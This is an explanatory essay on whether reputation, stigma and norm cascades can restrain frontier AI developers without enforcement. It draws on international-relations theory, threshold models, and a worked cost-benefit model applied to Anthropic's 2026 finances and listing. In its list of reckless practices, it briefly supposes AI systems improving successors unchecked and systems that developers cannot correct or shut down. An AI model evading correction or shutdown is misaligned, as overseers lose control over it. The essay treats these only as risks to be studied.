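# Can reputation and stigma restrain reckless frontier AI development without enforcement?

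## What would it mean for a norm to restrain AI developers without enforcement?

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A badly handled model could do harm far outside the company or country that built it. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, put binding duties on companies, but much of the world's AI policy still rests on promises that companies make at a government's request. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that a company faces no penalty for breaking such a promise. States have even less to fear, because no authority above them can punish a government for the models it builds.

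Without enforcement, a norm can restrain developers only through what others think of them. A developer with a bad name may lose researchers, customers or allies, and its leaders may dislike being the only ones in their field to do what everyone else condemns. Scholars of international politics have argued for decades over whether this pressure changes what powerful actors do or merely accompanies what they had already decided. Most of the concepts for asking the same question about AI come from that debate.

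### Norms, penalties and disgrace

A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, for how members of a group ought to behave. Habits lack this "ought": most people drink their coffee in the morning, but nobody thinks worse of those who drink it at night. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, identify norms by how people react. Breaking a norm draws disapproval and following it draws praise, though a norm that everyone takes for granted may draw no reaction. A norm can exist even while some actors break it, and their excuses are evidence of it. The United States explained why it felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines.

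A norm also doesn't have to be good. Finnemore and Sikkink mention racial superiority and divine right, which once had great force because enough people thought them proper. Engineers who admire whoever releases a product first and look down on whoever waits hold a norm that favours haste.

Enforcement means that a body with legal or coercive power imposes a penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a market ban or economic sanctions. A social sanction is a penalty that people impose without such power, by criticising, shunning, resigning or taking their custom elsewhere. The word "sanction" can mislead because it is used for both. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval a sanction, so even a frown would count. A trade embargo, by contrast,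 is enforcement, because a state's coercive power backs it.

A norm works without enforcement when actors comply because of criticism, resignations or boycotts rather than legal or coercive penalties. Some cases are borderline. A government that buys its AI models from the more careful company is acting as a customer, but it is enforcing a rule if it forbids others to buy from the careless one. A company that tightens its testing because it expects a law next year is responding to the prospect of enforcement, even if newspapers are also criticizing it.

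Reputation is what others expect of an actor based on its past conduct, together with the gains or losses that follow. A customer who leaves after a data leak usually leaves because he expects another one. Stigma is a mark of disgrace on an act, or on whoever commits it, that outlasts disapproval of the single instance. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman to describe how stigma takes hold. Others label the actor, tie the label to a stereotype, set the actor apart from themselves, and then lower its standing and treat it worse. A label alone is not enough. Her example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they appear. The ranking affects the allocation of aid but need not turn a low-ranked country into an outcast. The target can also refuse the disgrace or even take pride in it, so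 stigma may be less predictable than those who use it hope.

A taboo is a norm so strong that people reject the forbidden act without weighing its advantages and disadvantages. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, Tannenwald (2005) defines the taboo as the belief that such use is wrong, not as the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The distinction matters because realist scholars, who explain state conduct by power and interest, tend to attribute that record to little more than prudence.

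### Practices that people call reckless

Critics of frontier AI developers usually have one or more of these in mind:

- Releasing a model before testing it. Testing normally includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous, such as help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.
- Ignoring one's own danger thresholds. Many companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model shows them. A company that finds such an ability and carries on regardless has broken its own rule.
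- Poor protection of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. A thief who copies them has the model, and can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Letting AI systems improve their successors without oversight. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments for the next model and nobody checks the work, a fault in one generation could pass into the next before anyone notices.
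- Racing to systems nobody can control. Here the developer cuts short its safety work for fear that a rival will get there first, and may end up with a system that it cannot reliably correct or shut down.

Leading companies included red-teaming and the protection of weights in the voluntary commitments they gave the White House in 2023, which suggests that companies could at least agree to them in public. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough, though. Hardly anyone defends leaving weights open to theft, but some developers publish their weights on purpose so that outsiders can study and adapt the model, and some critics call that reckless as well. The rest of the list is more contentious. Some people see handing AI research over to AI systems as the most dangerous step a developer could take, while others see it as the fastest route to better medicine and safety research. Racing divides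 people most. A developer can argue that a less careful rival will build the same system anyway, so slowing down would be the irresponsible choice.

These disagreements bear directly on whether reputation can do anything. Finnemore and Sikkink treat a norm as a shared moral assessment that comes in varying strengths, according to how many actors share it. A developer whom nearly everyone in its field condemns is in a different position from one that has annoyed the members of a rival camp. (How an assessment spreads from a few advocates to a whole field, sometimes quite suddenly in what scholars call a norm cascade, is a subject of its own.)

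### Whose opinion could matter

A chief executive can feel shame, but stigma affects the company itself by causing it losses. Different audiences control different losses. Researchers who are hard to replace can resign. Customers can go to a competitor. Investors can withhold money or demand a higher return for the risk of a scandal. Peers, meaning other developers and the wider scientific community, decide whom to work with and whom to believe.

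For states, the main audiences are voters and allies. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons reviews research on why governments keep agreements that no third party can enforce. Some of that research gives voters a central role. Xinyuan Dai argues that even international bodies without enforcement power can matter, because they produce information about a government's conduct that voters can use against it at the next election. In Michael Tomz's survey experiments, people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. Simmons warns that survey answers do not easily translate into electoral pressure. The experiments also concerned law, and many AI standards are not law, so those standards may well have a weaker effect on voters.

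Allies and other governments also influence leaders in less material ways. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders follow norms partly to belong among their peers and partly to think well of themselves, and that citizens judge their own government by what other countries think of it. They admit that psychological research on individuals is hard to generalise to states. Campaigners often avoid this problem by criticising leaders by name.

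The audiences may want different things. Simmons cites the observation that a government may cultivate one reputation at home, for serving its constituents, and another abroad, for cooperating. An AI company faces a similar split if its investors want speed and its researchers want caution. We can't predict which way the company will lean just from knowing that it cares about its reputation.

### Telling restraint from coincidence

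When Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, its emissions were already far below the treaty's 1990 baseline because the Soviet economy had collapsed soon after that date. Russia could meet the standard without changing anything. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, uses the case to distinguish compliance, which means that conduct meets the standard, from effectiveness, which means that the actor would have behaved differently without the standard.

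*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the best-known statement of the problem. It responds to a group of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in this, and who concluded that future agreements could do without much punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the findings but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. Similarly, a school orchestra that chooses easy pieces will make few mistakes however little it rehearses. The important measure is a treaty's depth, by which they mean how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

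A simple model illustrates the link between the depth of an agreement and the punishment needed to sustain it. Two countries each levy a tariff of 100 percent and consider cutting it by the same amount. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the injured country will suspend the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of ending the deal permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

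The history Downs and colleagues cite fits this argument reasonably well. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no enforcement provisions and allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later agreements cut arsenals deeply without such provisions, which is awkward for the argument. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system behind the earlier build-up had ceased to exist, so comparing the later arsenals with its plans exaggerates what the agreements achieved.

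Applied to AI, the argument implies that a company's perfect record on a promise may show only that the promise was easy to keep. A company that would test its models anyway, because faulty products sell badly, gives up nothing by pledging to test them. But the argument leaves room for reputation to work. Downs and colleagues use "enforcement" broadly, to include retaliation by a single state acting alone, and they hold that a deterrent works only if the violator loses at least as much as it could gain from the violation. Under that condition, the loss does not have to come from a court or a customs office, and could come from enough researchers resigning or enough customers leaving.

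A deeper reply is that norms also change what actors want. The tariff model takes each country's wishes as given, but Finnemore and Sikkink argue that people who promote norms try to change those wishes. Their example is Henry Dunant, the Genevan who helped to found the Red Cross in the nineteenth century. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their military aims. A commander who came to believe this did not need to be threatened into following the rule. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in ideas, together with technology, prices and domestic politics, have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they complain that nobody knows how to bring such changes about on purpose.

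*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that an agreement can both attract actors already inclined to comply and constrain them once they join, so finding the first effect does not rule out the second. Meyer adds that low compliance can hide influence. A government may join a human rights treaty, fall short of it for years, and still treat its citizens better than it would have if it had not joined. Similarly, an AI company that promises outside testing and delivers half of it has broken its promise, but may still have tested more than it otherwise would.

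The test is therefore whether an actor gave up something it valued and whether reputation was the reason. A company might give up revenue or a lead over a rival, and a state might give up a military capability. Suppose a company holds back a finished model for three months of further testing. If it lacked the computing power to serve the model, it gave up nothing by waiting. If a regulator had threatened a fine, enforcement explains the delay. Reputation restrained the company if it was ready to sell, had a competitor close behind, and waited because its researchers would otherwise have walked out.

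The reply about changed wants complicates the first part of the test, because an actor that has come to find a practice repugnant gives up nothing by avoiding it. The comparison therefore has to start from what the actor wanted before the norm influenced it. If sincere conviction alone explains the change, the norm has worked without any help from reputation.

Evidence about AI companies is often limited. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, and especially whether they acted differently than they would have without it. Without such an account, outsiders have to infer this from the timing of decisions, any internal discussions that become public, and how similar developers behaved when fewer people were watching.

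## How does a norm spread, and when does it tip?

Women's suffrage spread slowly and then fast. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, campaigners took until 1930 to win women the vote in twenty countries. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink use this case to illustrate the "life cycle" of a norm. During the first stage, emergence, a few people argue for a new standard. Many norms never get past this stage, but if the advocates win over enough of the actors that matter, the norm reaches a tipping point. A norm cascade then begins, in which others adopt the norm quickly because so many already have. In the final stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without considering the alternative.

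### From campaign to habit

New norms start with people who want to change what their community regards as proper. Scholars call them norm entrepreneurs, and Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Emmeline Pankhurst played this role for suffrage. Their main tool is persuasion, much of which involves describing a familiar practice in new words so that people begin to see it as wrong. Politeness may not be enough. Suffragettes broke windows, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes, because the existing idea of proper conduct kept them out of politics. Leaders of such campaigns sacrifice a good deal, and Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain their motives without appealing to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea.

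Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and its other purposes may shape the norm. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. An AI safety standard promoted through an industry association may similarly favour whatever the association's members find easy to measure.

During a cascade, governments that have already adopted the norm, together with international organisations and campaign networks, press other governments to adopt it. They praise those who join and criticise or ridicule those who don't, which Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation. Governments also back the praise and blame with material rewards and penalties, so reputation isn't always the only cause of a cascade among states.

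States give in to pressure to adopt a norm partly because they want to belong and to be well thought of, motives that Finnemore and Sikkink call conformity and esteem. They also want legitimacy, because a government that others call a rogue loses trust abroad and may lose authority at home. In some conformity experiments, people say something plainly false rather than contradict their group, and they rely on the group even more when the facts are unclear. An AI developer unsure how much testing is enough may therefore copy other developers, whether or not those developers test adequately. Campaigners appeal to a leader's desire for esteem by publicising the gap between the leader's words and deeds. The leader can close that gap by behaving better or by deciding that the norm was never worth much.

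Once a norm is internalised, the main actors are professions and officials, who conform out of training and habit. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above all else, and a doctor who has absorbed this doesn't ask whether each patient is worth saving.

The history of women's suffrage supports the distinction between a norm's emergence and its cascade. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without such pressure. Influence from abroad is the most likely explanation, although the dates alone cannot show whether governments were seeking legitimacy or esteem, or simply trying to keep up with other countries.

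### How many adopters, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states, roughly a third of the total at the time, had accepted women's suffrage by 1930. Sixty states, also roughly a third, backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and seven months later 124 states joined the treaty.

Whether a norm tips depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain produced landmines, so their support mattered more to a ban than that of a country that neither made nor laid them. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But not every important state has to join, and the landmine cascade went ahead even though the United States stayed out of the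 treaty.

The number of states that endorse a norm may therefore be a misleading measure for AI. Most governments have no frontier AI developer on their territory, so a hundred of them could endorse a standard without changing how anyone builds a model. Only a few states are critical, and the absence of one may matter more than it did for landmines. Each country that gives up mines makes some fields safer even if others keep theirs, whereas one reckless AI developer could do harm everywhere, however careful the others are.

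Finnemore and Sikkink call these hypotheses tentative. They concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict where or when one will.

### The missing second mover

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already described a possible mechanism, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how neighbourhoods become segregated when residents leave once enough others of their own colour have left. An actor's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that actor does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds vary between actors.

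Suppose six AI developers are considering a rule against releasing a model before outsiders have tested it. The first will adopt the rule whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. The second will adopt it once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the sixth, which waits for the other five. When the first adopts the rule, the second does too. That makes two adopters, so the third follows, and this continues until all six have adopted it.

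If the second developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first developer still adopts the rule, but no one else will adopt it after only one developer has, so adoption stops at one developer out of six. The average threshold has risen only from 2.5 to about 2.7.

| Thresholds of the six developers | Developers that adopt |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3 |
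| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |

The adopters in each round are the developers whose thresholds are no higher than the number of adopters in the previous round. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share of the group with a threshold of x or less. The process stops when the share of adopters no longer changes from one round to the next.

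The table shows that the same small change does great damage near the start of the sequence and very little at the end. It also matters little which developer fills a gap. In the stalled group, persuading the third developer to move after one adopter instead of two would bring in all six, even if the second stayed as hesitant as before. A campaigner may therefore achieve more by winning over one hesitant firm at the right place in the sequence than by making every firm slightly more willing.

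Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting, meaning the number of others who must riot before they join, run from 0 to 99. Each person who joins triggers the next, until everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens, although the two are almost identical. Similarly, an industry in which only one company follows a safety rule may be full of companies that are nearly ready to follow it.

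Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness, so that simulated people sometimes joined too early or held back too long. In groups of 100 or 1,000 with fairly low thresholds, this made the outcome more predictable, because someone would eventually join by accident and bring the total up to the next person's threshold. Randomness made the outcome only slightly more predictable in groups of ten. Even after 100 rounds, the share that had joined varied between groups with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without the randomness. A small group tends to have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer members who might join by chance. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a cascade among them could depend on the temperament of one chief executive.

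A cascade can also run backwards. Granovetter's simple version doesn't allow people to drop out, but suppose each of the six developers keeps the rule only while enough others do. If the first abandons it, the sixth sees four others keeping it instead of five and leaves. The fifth then sees three and leaves too, and so on until nobody is left. If the sixth had left first, the other five would have stayed.

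### An experiment with names

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether tipping points exist outside simulations. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and shown a photograph of a face, and both typed a name for it. Each player earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a common name. Then confederates of the experimenters, who made up between 15 and 35 percent of the group, began using a different name and stuck to it.

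In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 percent were. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The result fits a prediction that Centola and colleagues had made from earlier data, in which players appeared to base their choice on roughly their last twelve encounters. A simulation of players with that memory tipped when confederates made up about 24 percent of the group.

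They warn that 25 percent isn't a universal figure. In their simulations, people who remember a hundred encounters need a committed minority of about 40 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical range at 20 to 30 percent and stresses that the threshold depends on who meets whom. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a very small minority can succeed if people have only a limited tendency to change their views. None of these percentages transfers easily to a group of six companies, where 25 percent would be one and a half companies. They also measure something different from Finnemore and Sikkink's third, which counts every state that has adopted a norm, even half-heartedly.

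A greater difficulty is that players in the naming game gave up very little. Both names were equally good, and a player who left the common one lost ten cents, so self-interest kept everyone in line. A developer that delays a profitable model loses revenue whatever its rivals do, and it might profit most by releasing while they wait. (Whether a good reputation can outweigh that temptation is a question in its own right.)

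Centola and colleagues also simulated unequal rewards. Each player multiplied a name's payoff by how often it had come up recently and chose the name with the higher result. When the old name paid twice as much, the new one had to appear in more than two-thirds of recent encounters before an ordinary player would use it, yet a committed minority could still tip the group. When the new name paid twice as much, a committed minority of less than 10 percent was enough. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a similar result for language models playing a naming game, where it took a larger minority to dislodge the name that the models favoured from the outset. But players in Centola's simulation earned nothing unless they matched. That resembles a common format for reporting AI accidents, which is useful to a company only if others use it, but not profit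 that one company can collect by itself. For a rule that costs money, other people's disapproval would have to take the place of the ten-cent penalty.

### Costly norms and hidden opinions

Social disapproval can be strong enough to make people risk death and break the law, as it did with duelling. Alexander Hamilton, the American statesman, thought duelling immoral and irresponsible towards his family, but in 1804 he accepted a duel with Aaron Burr for fear of public discredit, and Burr killed him. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, use his case to introduce norms that people follow to their own detriment because others would look down on them if they stopped. More than a third of duels in early nineteenth-century France ended in a death, and duelling was generally illegal.

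In Jindani and Young's model, an action is worth −c − λD to the person who takes it, where c is the burden of the action itself, D is the average disapproval it draws from others, and λ is how much people care about disapproval. If λ falls, as it might when people move to cities and rely less on their neighbours, what happens depends on how people judge small departures from the norm.

Suppose three developers each spend two months testing a model, at a cost of 2, and each disapproves of any developer that tests less than it does, by the square of the shortfall in months. A developer's total loss is its testing cost plus λ times the average disapproval across the group. A developer that cuts testing to one month spends 1 and draws one unit of disapproval from each of the other two, an average of two-thirds. If λ is 2, its total loss is about 2.3, so everyone keeps to two months. If λ falls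 to 1, the loss is only about 1.7, and a developer will make the cut. Skipping the tests altogether would still bring a loss of about 2.7, so no developer does that at first. Once the others have also moved to one month, skipping brings a loss of only about 0.7, compared with 1 for testing, and eventually nobody tests.

The norm behaves differently if people condemn a small shortcut almost as harshly as a large one. As λ falls, nothing changes at first, because even a small shortcut brings heavy condemnation. Then the norm either survives or collapses entirely. Jindani and Young think that duelling in Britain, which disappeared suddenly in the mid-nineteenth century, fits this pattern. French duelling, by contrast, went through a milder stage in which duellists returned to swords and often stopped at first blood, and the share of duels that ended in death fell to about 2 percent. Strictness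 about details may therefore protect a safety norm from slow erosion, but the norm may then fail without warning.

Jindani and Young also consider people who gain standing by outdoing others, such as billionaires, whose yachts have grown from an average of 60 metres to 80 in twenty years. Such norms escalate until keeping up becomes too great a burden, then collapse and may start again. An industry that admires whoever trains the largest model could follow the same pattern. The cases are only illustrations, though, because Jindani and Young already knew how they had ended, and no one has measured how much nineteenth-century gentlemen cared about disapproval.

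Hamilton's objections to duelling also show that a norm can survive among people who dislike it. People under social pressure may publicly profess something other than what they privately want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. As long as everyone does this, each person overestimates support for the status quo, and a small event that leads a few to speak up can bring out many more. Macy and Evtushenko list this among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right but could not admit it without losing face.

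People may not change a norm even when they know others are unhappy with it. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups often kept a norm that a large majority disliked when support for a change took effect only after a delay. Talking helped people agree on what to do at once, but did not necessarily lead them to change the norm when its future was very uncertain.

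Hidden opinions could strengthen or weaken a norm against reckless AI development. If many engineers privately think their company releases models too fast, but each believes the others are content, a few resignations might reveal that the worried engineers are a majority. But executives may also praise caution in public because everyone else does. If so, the norm has less support than it appears to, and one executive openly rejecting it might be enough to reveal this.

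### How norms lose their hold

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States, long a leading champion of the ban on torture, subjected prisoners to methods that much of the world called torture. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends with internalisation, so it does not obviously explain such a reversal. McKeown, in *Norm regress*, extends the life cycle by running it in reverse. He treats senior members of the Bush administration as norm revisionists, who campaigned against an established norm much as entrepreneurs campaign for a new one. They recast a humanitarian question as one of national security. In his account, the norm lost legitimacy inside the United States first, and further torture by liberal states could cause the same crisis of legitimacy internationally.

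The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2012, doubted McKeown's evidence. She argued that he relies heavily on the American public's apathy, and that other governments' reactions would be a better measure. If those governments thought less of the United States, the violation may have damaged its standing and left the norm intact. But she valued his distinction between a government that breaks a rule and denies it and one that claims the rule no longer applies. If McKeown is right, activists who force a government to defend its conduct openly may harm the norm they want to protect. Similarly, an AI company that publicly calls a safety test pointless gives its competitors an argument for dropping it too, while one that secretly skips the test leaves the standard in place.

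García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, disputes the assumption that people follow an internalised norm almost automatically. She counts a norm as internalised when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural acceptance by the people it concerns. People can still break such a norm or argue about how it applies. When the Bush administration's lawyers argued over which interrogation methods amounted to torture, they at least conceded that torture was forbidden. García Iommi does accept that norms can regress, and adds regression to the norm life cycle as a fourth stage. A norm may regress because it becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another.

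McKeown treats open dispute by a leading state as an early sign that a norm is declining, while García Iommi treats it as something norms ordinarily go through. Later events give both accounts some support. President Obama moved to ban cruel treatment of detainees as one of his first acts in 2009, so the decline was at least reversible, but many Americans still did not regard torture as taboo afterwards.

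### Is the theory circular?

Finnemore and Sikkink use excuses and other justifications, rather than conduct, as their evidence for a norm. This avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a norm from the way states behave and then explaining the behaviour by the norm. The method works reasonably well for showing that a norm exists, but less well for finding its tipping point, because historians usually locate that by when adoption sped up.

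Thresholds raise the same problem. Granovetter admits that inferring them from the order in which people acted is "tautological". He describes a better test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. But some of the circumstances may have changed during the years studied, which weakens the result. The naming experiment is a cleaner test because its designers predicted the tipping point in advance and chose the size of each minority.

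People may also act at the same time without influencing one another. Max Weber's example, which Granovetter borrows, is a street full of people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. If several AI companies adopt the same safety rule within a month, they may be following one another or responding to the same alarming news or draft law. This is a cascade only if the later companies would not have adopted the rule without the earlier ones.

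The complaint that scholars study mainly successes is harder to answer. McKeown describes a related "nice norm bias", in which scholars neglect how even well-established norms can unravel. Finnemore and Sikkink do discuss one failure, the temperance movement, which never reached a tipping point even though many of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. They suggest that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has a short and obvious chain of causes. Norms against drinking and smoking gained force once people learned about harm to unborn children and bystanders. Many of the dangers of advanced AI are hypothetical or reach their victims through a long chain of events, so on this argument a norm against creating them starts at a disadvantage.

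But a single failure is too little for a good comparison. The estimate that norms tip once about a third of states adopt them is based on norms that did tip, and nobody can judge it without knowing how many others reached a third and stalled. Anyone who expects a cascade among AI developers would need to name the critical developers in advance and say what each is waiting for before it adopts the norm.

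## When is a good reputation worth more than the gain from breaking a norm?

A developer that breaks a safety norm usually profits at once, while the damage to its reputation builds up over years. Suppose a company has promised to let outsiders test each new model before release. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would earn the company an extra $500 million. If people find out, some customers and researchers will leave, which will cost it $100 million in every later quarter. Whether the company keeps its promise depends on how likely people are to find out and how much it values earnings in those later quarters.

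### One gain against many losses

Let G be the immediate gain, p the probability that others notice the breach, and L the loss in every later period if they do. Let δ (delta) be the weight that the company gives to the next period compared with the present one. With a δ of 0.95, a dollar next quarter is worth 95 cents now, a dollar the quarter after that about 90 cents, and so on. The losses add up to L(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals Lδ/(1 − δ). Since nobody may notice, the company multiplies this by p. It complies if

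pLδ/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

The figures below are purely illustrative and keep G at $500 million and L at $100 million a quarter.

| p | δ | Expected loss | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | $950 million | Complies |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $200 million | Breaks the norm |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | $380 million | Breaks the norm |

Fairly small changes in p or δ can reverse the company's decision. If p is 0.5, the company complies only when δ is at least about 0.91. If δ is 0.95, it complies only when p is at least about 0.26. The company would also skip the tests if customers forgave it after a year, because the expected loss in the top row would fall from $950 million to about $176 million.

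L can include non-financial losses. For example, an executive may hate being despised by former colleagues, and that counts toward L if it affects the decision.

### How large are the gain and the loss?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). For a company of this size, the $500 million in the example is less than three days' revenue, and the loss of $100 million a quarter is about 0.6 percent of quarterly revenue.

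A more realistic gain from a breach would be larger. Suppose that holding back a model for a month of tests would cost Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or $1.68 billion. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, it would wait if a breach would cost it just over 1 percent of its current quarterly revenue in every later quarter. With δ at 0.8, the loss would have to be 5 percent. A company whose customers can switch to a competitor could lose either amount, so the condition can hold even in a rich industry.

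The industry's spending makes delay more expensive, though. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that must pay for computers whether or not it has customers can't comfortably leave a finished model unsold. These bills also make losing a customer more harmful, so they raise both G and L. But the revenue from an early release is nearly certain, whereas customers may never leave.

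In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors can now push down the company's share price within minutes of a scandal, but they have less power to replace its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust generally chooses the majority of directors. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. These arrangements may protect managers whether they want to delay a model or rush it.

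Anthropic's SEC filing spends about 90 pages warning investors about events that could harm its "reputation and brand", business or finances, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how much reputation affects their decisions.

### Do customers leave over safety?

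There is little sign so far that customers leave in large numbers. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the practical quality of its models. Customers disliked several versions of Claude, a competing model from OpenAI was impressive, and there were problems with the data retention rules for Fable, another Anthropic model. Data retention is a matter of trust, but it concerns customers' own information rather than danger to everyone else. This is one commentator's reading, and a survey of departing customers would be better evidence.

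Investors were not deterred either, at least at first. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters against using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. The shares closed 17 percent above their offer price, although American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company was then worth about $1.76 trillion, but its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). A fall of that size would be far larger than almost any gain from skipping a test. But Nolan does not connect it with safety, and a share price reflects too many other things to measure disgrace.

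Customers who care about safety may have no better company to switch to. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published grades for nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds. The grades are open to dispute, because the reviewers relied largely on published policies and many already worried about advanced AI. But if the grades are roughly right, customers gain little safety by switching between the leading companies. A boycott is a much weaker threat to a group of sellers who have all relaxed the same rule than to one careless seller.

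DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish the weights of cheap, capable models, which customers can run on their own or rented computers. This makes it easier to leave a careless American company, which could raise L, but also easier to leave a careful company whose tests have made its product late or expensive, which raises G. The net effect depends on why customers switch. Someone who moves to DeepSeek to save money is not rewarding caution, since the institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek a failing grade.

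Developers that give their weights away are also harder to punish. They may have few paying customers to lose, and users who have downloaded a model can keep running it after its developer is disgraced. Mistral, a French developer that also received a failing grade, told Axios that such grading penalises openness. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need to an open model and that outsiders can examine it. If so, openness might raise p, the chance that somebody notices a fault, but it does not make the model easier to withdraw afterwards. On balance, cheap rivals probably weaken the threat of a damaged reputation, because buyers notice a lower price immediately but may never notice a danger to strangers.

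### One good name or several?

The condition so far treats L as fixed, but the damage from a breach depends on what people expected. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) offers a simple theory of this for states. A good reputation is valuable because others believe the state's promises and concede more in return for them. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it gives up no more than some amount X by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y. A state's reputation changes when it does something unexpected. Iceland and Lesotho, for example, would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade each other, because everyone would expect them to keep it.

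Suppose that X is $1 billion for a trusted AI company and Y is $200 million for a distrusted one, and that keeping a promise to test costs either of them $500 million. If the trusted company skips the tests, it surprises observers and its reputation suffers. If the distrusted company skips them, observers learn nothing new, although it could improve its reputation by doing the tests. If keeping the promise instead costs $5 billion, observers expect both companies to break it, so neither loses reputation by doing so.

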